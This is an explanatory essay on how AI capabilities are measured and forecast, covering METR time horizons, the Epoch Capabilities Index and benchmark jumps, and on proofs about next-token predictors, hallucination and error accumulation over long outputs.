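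METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review account, some abilities were still improving exponentially on much longer tasks, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

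### Benchmark hours and working hours

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that such tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of testers. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts part of this criticism and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found that time horizons grew exponentially at similar rates, but their lengths differed greatly between domains.

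Records from inside companies show a larger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released on their employees' use of AI. He estimates the horizon at an 80 percent success rate to be about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in those extrapolations.

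These data are closer to real use, but employees can choose what to delegate, whereas METR's suite has the same tasks for every model. If employees give a better model messier work, its success rate may hardly rise even though it can do more.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many of them into one longer scale. Epoch AI fits it to 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. For each benchmark it assumes that a model's expected score depends on its index value c through a logistic curve:

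score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here the midpoint d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is its slope. A single fit estimates d and s for every benchmark and c for every model. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model.

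The top score on this index has risen almost linearly over time, at a rate that Epoch AI estimated at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI later analysed reasoning models separately, meaning models trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released less than three months earlier. Other models take about a year to gain that much, so in this analysis the top score jumped when reasoning models appeared and then rose faster than before.

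The date of the bend is uncertain. The estimate of April 2024 is five months before o1-mini's release, and Epoch AI dated a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizons to October. The 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, which covers at least a year of progress at the earlier rate.

A straight line on this index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points a year, every four months. Both figures are close to METR's estimates. This agreement only modestly supports either trend, because the five-point rule comes from models that appear in both records.

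The straightness of the trend also depends on the formula. Benchmark scores rank the models, but they don't determine whether the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 140 to 150. The relative size of those steps comes from assuming that the benchmark curves are logistic. Stretching the upper part of the scale and changing the curves to match would fit the scores equally well, but progress would then appear to accelerate.

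### Single benchmarks that shot up

A benchmark score must lie between 0 and 100 percent, so steady growth in ability produces an S-curve. The table shows a hypothetical series of models that gains 5 index points every four months, scored on two benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 150, but their slopes are 0.2 and 0.4.

| Month | Index | Score, slope 0.2 | Score, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
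| 0 | 135 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 140 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 145 | 27% | 12% |
| 12 | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 155 | 73% | 88% |
| 20 | 160 | 88% | 98% |
| 24 | 165 | 95% | 99.8% |

On the steeper benchmark, the score barely leaves zero in the first four months and then gains 76 points in the eight months around the middle, even though the models improve at the same rate throughout. The curve is steep because the questions are about equally hard, so models become able to answer most of them at about the same time. This differs from the exact-match effect because it can occur even when each question gives full credit for one short answer.

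The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, is one of the fastest on record. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best model scored 0.5 percent in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September.

Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), helps show whether this rise could be the middle of an S-curve, because the log-odds rise in a straight line if ability does. The three scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a gain of about one unit a month both before and after July, even though the score itself rose by 30 points in the first four months and by 33 in the next six weeks. The scores are therefore consistent with a steady rise in ability, but three models from two companies are too few to establish one.

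The slope is harder to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent on the puzzles in March. It and Claude Opus 5 are 6.6 points apart on Epoch AI's index, and a logistic curve through their two puzzle scores has a slope of about 0.67, which is steeper than the slope for either benchmark in the table. Either the puzzles are unusually similar in difficulty, or models improved faster at them than at other tasks.

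The software around the model also made a large difference. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation obtained that score on the same day as the 62.7 percent, with a setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs. The 62.7 percent is the better comparison for the March score of 0.5 percent, because the 99.9 percent reflects a change of setup as well as a change of model.

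Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first version had 50 problems, so 5 percent was only two or three correct answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42 percent of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Wrong answer keys lower the scores of good models, so the corrections may explain part of the rise, but only a small part, because no plausible number of wrong keys explains a gain of more than 90 points.

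### What changed along with the date

If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, a horizon that grows 3.6-fold a year follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.80, and one that grows 17-fold a year follows a power law with an exponent of 1.77. No single power law can produce both, so if the faster trend is real, something besides training compute contributed to it.

Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the index, which is nearly a year's progress at the recent rate. The two scores fit an upward trend when plotted by release date, but they would slope downward if plotted against training compute.

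DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because the company built both V3, released in December 2024, and its reasoning model R1, released the following month, from the same pretrained network. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90 percent intervals do not overlap. Larger-scale next-token pretraining cannot explain this gain, which came from reinforcement learning and other further training, and from the longer reasoning that R1 writes before it answers. The index scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the gain came from the added training and how much from the longer reasoning.

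The choice of models also distorts these records. A frontier record keeps only the best score so far, so it can never fall, and when several models are close, the top score tends to belong to the one whose measurement error was most favourable. METR does not test every important release and had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 by August 2026. Developers may also train towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch's staff gave six models real tasks from their own work, and that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

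### Whether progress sped up again after 2025

On the index, the best reasoning models show no further acceleration up to the middle of 2026. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026.

METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. After 11 weeks inside the company, it reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These figures, given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, come from Anthropic's own version of the index, and the data included three unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos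 with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

Both findings can be true. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best public models gained 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and at the top of the index by June 2026. A company that catches up has to improve faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier advances at a constant pace. Naam objects on these grounds to treating Anthropic's record as evidence about the whole field, but catching up cannot explain the gains that Anthropic's unreleased models made beyond the public frontier.

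The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce it. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess attributed about 80 percent of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year during the same months that its staff came to rely on AI, so the public scores cannot separate the two explanations.

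## Mathematical proofs: what next-token predictors can represent and learn

A proof can apply to every model of a certain kind, including ones nobody has built, but only if its assumptions hold. Proofs about next-token prediction address three different questions: whether suitable parameters exist, whether training would find them, and what behaviour the training objective rewards. People often cite a result about one of these questions as if it settled another.

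### The cost of computing the next token

By the chain rule, for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor matches it exactly. The rule doesn't limit how much computation the predictor does for each token. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) compare this to outputting a finished book word by word, which anyone can do in a single pass even though writing the book took many rounds of revision.

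Computing the right probability for the next token can take an enormous amount of work. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves this with strings that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One of the paper's formulas, "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)", can be followed by 1101, which makes A1, A2 and A4 true and A3 false. Checking a complete string is quick. But if all valid endings are equally likely, a model can give the right probability for the first digit only if it knows what share of the valid endings start with 1. For this formula, the share is 8 out of 11, or 73 percent. Finding the share by trying every possible ending takes 16 checks with four variables and about 10^30 with 100.

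Even finding out whether that probability is zero can be as hard as solving the formula. Given any formula F, we can add a new first variable B and form the formula "B is false, or F is true". This new formula always has a solution with B false, and it has one with B true exactly when F has a solution. A model that could always correctly determine whether the digit 1 could come next could therefore determine whether any such formula F has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find.

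Lin and colleagues assume that any method for solving the satisfiability problem for every formula, even with hints prepared in advance for each formula length, needs running time or hints that grow faster than any fixed power of the length. The hints stand for trained parameters, which may have taken any amount of data and computation to find. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, an ordinary next-token predictor needs parameters or running time that grow faster than any fixed power of the length to match the distribution at all lengths, or even to approximate its next-token probabilities to within a constant factor.

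The theorem concerns an architecture that does a limited amount of computation per token, so it would hold for any training objective. It does not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, and Lin and colleagues do not know whether most easily checked sets of strings cause the same problem. A next-token predictor can still read one of these formulas with a complete set of values and write "valid" or "invalid" as its next token, because checking is easy.

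One alternative is an energy-based model, which LeCun and colleagues described in 2006. It scores a whole text without splitting the score into next-token probabilities, so it can represent the distribution over formulas and solutions. However, sampling a text from such a model can be intractable, and in that case it would be no better than a next-token model at producing solutions. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) compares switching to energy-based models with a change in linguistics in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced complex step-by-step rules with direct descriptions of which forms are best.

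The practical gains have been smaller than the theory might suggest. In pilot experiments by Lin and colleagues, energy-based models predicted unseen text worse than comparable next-token predictors. A hybrid that multiplied a pretrained next-token predictor's probabilities by a learned correction did slightly better than the predictor alone, with two network designs and three text collections.

The other way around this limit is to let the model write extra tokens that don't count as part of the final text. Lin and colleagues prove that this lets a next-token predictor generate exactly the right set of strings for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In their construction, the model writes the extra tokens first, so it can choose values and then write a formula that they satisfy. This doesn't help when the formula comes from a user's prompt, so it doesn't turn the model into a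 general solver.

### Serial steps in a network of fixed depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at once. The network can therefore perform only a limited number of sequential operations before it produces a token, however long the input is. Making the network wider lets it do more in parallel but doesn't increase the number of sequential operations.

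Suppose five objects stand in the order ABCDE, and a text lists four swaps: positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 4. The order becomes CBADE, CBEDA, CEBDA and then DEBCA. Each step is easy for a model that writes out every new order, because it needs only the previous order and the next swap. A model that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could merge neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then merge those in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds of merging and a million would take 20, so a long enough list would need more rounds than any given network has layers.

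Complexity theorists doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the growing number of rounds. TC0 is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a manageable number of simple gates, including majority-vote gates. NC1 is the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1. A fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a review of such proofs, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought point to the same limit. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists believe, no such transformer can track swaps correctly on lists of every length.

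Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved the same kind of limit for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. To keep every number a single token, they used arithmetic modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They also assumed that the network's numerical precision grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Under these conditions, a fixed-depth network that answers directly would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. The difficulty comes from how much of the arithmetic has to wait for earlier results, rather than from the total amount of arithmetic.

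The same team then constructed small transformers that solve both tasks by writing out their working. Five layers with five attention heads each are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four such layers are enough for the equations. At each arithmetic step, the model works out one operation and copies the rest of the expression, so an expression with 51 numbers, 50 operators and no brackets takes about 2,500 tokens of working. Each written token goes back into the network as input, so the sequence of dependent operations can be as long as the written solution.

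*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of intermediate tokens it writes before answering. In the table, n is the number of input tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | With n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC0 |
| About log n | About 10 | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
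| About n | About 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including tracking the swaps |
| A fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in time that is some fixed power of n |

They found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of tokens would help solve, so writing a few words before answering may add little. They expect it would be impractical to run a large transformer for a number of steps that is a high power of the input length. Even that many steps would not solve the satisfiability problem efficiently if, as most theorists believe, no ordinary computer program can.

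The upper limits in the table apply to any transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically. The proofs that written steps add power need more specific assumptions. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each attention head gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the others, a token cannot attend to itself, and the network uses a slightly unusual form of normalisation. Other work has relaxed the precision assumption. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), the proof in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) covers models with finite precision and shows that written steps let a constant number of layers do serial work that would otherwise need proportionally many.

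The best reply to the impossibility results is that they concern inputs of unlimited length. If one round of merging swaps took four layers, an 80-layer transformer could handle about a million swaps without writing out intermediate steps. Malach cites a 2022 proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can simulate finite-state machines with surprisingly few layers. So when a large model loses track of 30 swaps, the more likely reason is that it never learned the method in training, not that TC0 limits it.

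These limits come from the network's fixed depth, not from the next-token objective. In these proofs, generating one token at a time overcomes them. A looped transformer can also overcome them, because it adds serial steps by running its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results in which looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with the same number of iterations, and can do strictly more when both are limited to a logarithmic number of iterations.

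### Learning from written-out steps

Constructing a transformer by hand shows that good parameters exist, but training might never reach them. Malach's theorem does cover training, and it holds even for linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum over the preceding tokens for each candidate and choose the highest. In a single step, such a predictor cannot compute the "exclusive or" of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With one intermediate token z, it can:

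z = 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if x1 + x2 − 2z ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

If both bits are 1, then z is 1, the second sum is 0, and the answer is 0. If only one bit is 1, then z is 0, the second sum is 1, and the answer is 1. A single weighted sum can't produce these answers, but setting z to 0 or 1 between the two sums makes them possible. Any computer program can be broken down into steps like these, and the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the program's running time.

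Learning is easy in this setting because the training text shows the result of every step, so each step is a separate linear problem that standard methods solve efficiently. The proof also shows that if a model predicts every token of a chain correctly under teacher forcing, where it is given the true preceding tokens, it will generate the same chain by itself, since its own tokens never differ from the true ones. To keep the chance of any mistake in a 1,000-token chain below 1 percent, the proof requires each step to fail at most once in 100,000 cases.

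The theorem assumes that each token follows from the earlier ones by a fixed rule that the model can represent, and that the training text includes the full chain of steps. The second condition is demanding. Malach's training data come from running a linear model that simulates the target program, so someone must already have the program, or at least complete records of its work. Malach suggests that if any computer program could achieve artificial general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn to do the same, but the training text would still have to contain records of how that program reaches its answers.

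Without the intermediate steps, learning can be extremely slow. One example is finding the parity of an unknown selection of n bits, a larger version of the task on which Baherwani's transformers stayed on long plateaus. Variants of gradient descent, the usual training method, need on the order of 2^n steps when they see only inputs and answers, or about a billion for 30 bits. A linear predictor can learn the task efficiently if it is also given intermediate tokens, and the number it needs grows only as log n. Malach calls the number of tokens required the length complexity of a task. In one of his constructions, a more powerful predictor that handles k bits in a single step needs only about n/k tokens, but the amount of training it needs rises exponentially with k because it has to discover the missing steps itself.

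To test the role of the data, Malach trained a simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples that spelled out the whole procedure. The network got 96.9 percent of new problems exactly right, the same as a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned for arithmetic. GPT-4 had scored 5.3 percent in those researchers' tests, but the comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because the small network did nothing but multiply and had special tokens for pairs of digits. Good data also did not guarantee success, since a transformer with 70 million parameters trained on the same kind of data got only 72 percent of individual digits right.

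Feng and colleagues found a similar effect of written steps in transformers. Models trained to give answers directly on arithmetic, equations and two classic optimisation problems mostly had accuracy below 60 percent. Models trained on worked solutions learned all four tasks and did well on problems longer than those in training.

Malach's theorem is therefore mainly about data. It refutes the claim that next-token training can never produce complex reasoning, but not the claim that such training fails on ordinary text, where writers leave out most of their intermediate work. The theorem also doesn't show that the training works on the tasks that concern Bachmann and Nagarajan, where the first token of the answer depends on work missing from the text.

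### Calibration and false statements

The third question is what a model does if training succeeds. Kalai and Vempala prove that a model that fits its training text well should make false statements at a certain rate, even if the text contains no errors. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts.

Their argument uses a statistical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, then about 20 percent of the facts in new text from the same source will not be in the sample. A calibrated model assigns probabilities that match how often things actually occur, so it has to give about 20 percent of its probability to statements that were not in the sample. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of the plausible statements about lunches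 are false than true, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

For facts of one kind, the bound is

false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6·ln(6/δ)/n)

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents n, and e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose there are a million documents, M is 20 percent, there are a million false statements for every true one, and δ is 1 percent. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.006, so a perfectly calibrated model would make false statements at least 19 percent of the time.

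A model that only repeated facts from its training text would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give all its probability to facts that make up just 80 percent of new text. Its miscalibration would be about 20 points, which would reduce the bound to zero.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact, and that all the facts are true. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt. Another version allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but its bound is looser. The proof assumes nothing about the network's design, so the theorem is about the objective of matching the text's distribution and how often facts occur in the text. A model that learned the same distribution without predicting tokens one at a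 time would have the same problem.

Kalai and Vempala caution that their result does not prove that false statements are inevitable. Training after pretraining can reduce them by making the model less calibrated, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after reinforcement learning. There is also no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to articles that its training text mentions many times. The theorem therefore sets no limit on reasoning or planning, and invented references to well-known articles must have another cause, perhaps limited capacity.

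Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. To turn a language model into a judge, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They test this judge on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. In the version without prompts, with V as the number of valid statements, they prove that

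rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging − V/E − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their true share of the text. For birthdays, each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives, so V/E is only about 0.003. If the judge is wrong about 10 percent of birthday statements and the gap is small, nearly 20 percent of the birthday statements the model writes will be wrong. Again, the proof does not depend on next-word prediction or on transformers.

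Other proofs make broader claims but are less informative about actual models. Majumdar's working paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier proofs that false statements are inevitable show only that errors must occur somewhere, not how often. A model that must err on some input could still almost never err in use. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar objection in its title.

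Majumdar defines a ceiling that applies to every kind of model: the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the prompt removes. If the output is uncertain by 10 bits and the prompt removes 6, the ceiling is 60 percent. Majumdar puts it at 100 percent for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, and lower for creative writing. A low ceiling for poetry means only that the prompt does not determine which poem the model should write, and a reader might be happy with any of thousands. The ceiling does not limit models on the tasks disputed in the debate over reasoning, because the problem fixes the answer.

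### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach models to admit when they don't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so on average it scores higher than one that says "I don't know". When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

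Deducting three points for a wrong answer would change the incentive to guess. A guess with a probability p of being right would score p − 3(1 − p) points on average, so it would beat "I don't know" only when p was above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, because adding a few tests for false statements would have little effect while many others still reward guessing.

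This argument assumes that developers train or select models to do well on such tests. If they do, the incentive applies to any system that takes the tests, whether or not it learned by predicting tokens. Developers could remove the incentive without changing the pretraining objective, by rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" when its chance of being right is low.

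## Long outputs: the error-accumulation argument and measurements of it

Malach's proof requires a very low error rate at every step, because the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the chain of reasoning. LeCun has used the same arithmetic to argue that autoregressive language models are doomed. His argument concerns generation, so it applies even to a model that learned its training text very well.

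### The formula and its assumptions

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers in a small part of it. If each new token has a probability e of leaving that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent at 69 tokens and 13 percent at 200. LeCun added that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". For support, he cited *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how language models fail on problems with many steps. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula for exact match, with 1 − e as the accuracy per token.

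Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the slide. He had already called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

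The error-accumulation argument depends less on the assumption that errors are independent than on the assumption that the error rate is constant. Let e_t be the probability that token t leaves the correct part of the tree, given that all earlier tokens stayed inside it. By the chain rule, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n), whether or not the errors are independent. This product shrinks exponentially only if the error rate stays above some minimum. If a 200-token answer has only ten tokens at which the model could make an unrecoverable error, with a 1 percent chance at each, the answer is right 90 percent of the time.

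Whether the assumption about recovery holds depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, notices the slip and corrects it to 102. If every token has to be right, the answer is wrong despite the correction. If only the final number matters, the slip does no harm, and e is the probability of an error that the model never corrects, which can be far lower than the probability of a slip.

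### Errors that a model can repair

Miranda's alternative is a chain with two states, on course and off course. If a model on course errs with probability a at each step, and a model off course repairs the error with probability r, the chance of being on course after n steps is

P(on course) = r/(a + r) + a/(a + r) · (1 − a − r)^n

With a = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the first term is 0.952, and the second fades within about ten steps. The model is therefore on course about 95 percent of the time, however long the output is. It has only a 13 percent chance of making no errors in 200 steps, but most of its errors no longer matter by the end.

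Complete recovery and no recovery are both idealisations, so the last column of the table assumes that one error in 20 is permanent and the model can repair the rest.

| Steps | No repair | Every error repairable | One error in 20 permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 95% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 95% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion | 95% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 95% | 0.8% |

With permanent errors, the decline is exponential again, but about a twentieth as fast. On very long tasks, the rate of permanent errors therefore matters more than the total number of errors.

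A model can repair an error only if it detects the error and can still undo the consequences. An arithmetic slip in a chain of thought is easy to detect and undo, because the model can redo the sum before it answers. In programming, a failed test reveals a bug. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, rejects an invalid step, and the model can try another. But a model that must answer directly cannot retract anything, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot get it back. A misread request is also dangerous, because later work might never reveal the mistake. Miranda proposes testing whether models paired with a checker follow the two-state chain more closely than LeCun's formula, but has not reported any data.

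### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

The formula also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, keep LeCun's assumptions and ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s. With an accuracy of p per step, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
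| 90% | 7 | none |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.9 points to a score on single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Each doubling of the feasible length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. At 50 percent success, going from one step to two requires accuracy to rise from 50 to 71 percent, while going from 128 steps to 256 requires a rise from 99.46 to only 99.73 percent. The exponential growth in METR's time horizons is therefore compatible with scores on short questions that barely change.

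Voting can reduce errors without a better model. Suppose each attempt at a step fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, and all wrong attempts agree. A majority vote of three attempts is then wrong 0.03 percent of the time, which raises the number of steps that can be completed with a 50 percent chance of success from 69 to about 2,300. A majority vote of seven would raise it to about two million. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved a task of a million steps by decomposing it and voting in this way.

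The method needs a task that divides into separate steps, and attempts that don't all fail in the same way. If every copy of a model misreads a step in the same way, voting can't correct the mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps their models could carry out, so the calculation for independent attempts is a best case.

### A simple sum that goes on too long

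Long tasks usually require planning and knowledge as well as careful execution, so a failure can have several causes. To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning.

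All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge beyond the dictionary in the prompt.

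Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This was partly because the models had to read more text, but Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models' own mistakes also contributed. To test this, they replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but errors in the history made them less accurate too. The team calls this effect self-conditioning and reports that it also occurs in more realistic tests of agents.

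Next-token training plausibly explains this. A model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list full of wrong sums may be another wrong sum. Teacher forcing adds to the problem because the model is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. For these models, LeCun's formula is too optimistic if e is estimated from the first turn, since each error raises the chance of the next.

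Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh. In models that don't reason before answering, removing earlier turns from the input also weakened self-conditioning, which supports the second reason. Asking those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

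In another test, models received all the words at once and had to return the total. The team searched for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, handled no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, built from the same pretrained network as V3, handled more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

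If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, its result would imply about one error per 9,750 steps. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, it would have had about three chances in ten billion of getting 2,176 steps right. The test can't show whether GPT-5 avoided errors or corrected them, but either way, its rate of uncorrected errors was far below the 1 percent in the usual example, even though it wrote one token at a time. Adding numbers is an easy case, however, because the order of the additions doesn't matter and a model can split the work. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

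### Do agents have a half-life?

Agents' results on METR's longer and more varied tasks provide another test. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same risk of failure in every minute that a task would take a person. With t as the human time and h as METR's 50 percent time horizon, the success rate is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent has a 25 percent chance of completing a task twice that long. Ord thought a constant risk of failure per minute would make sense if tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed and agents recover poorly from mistakes.

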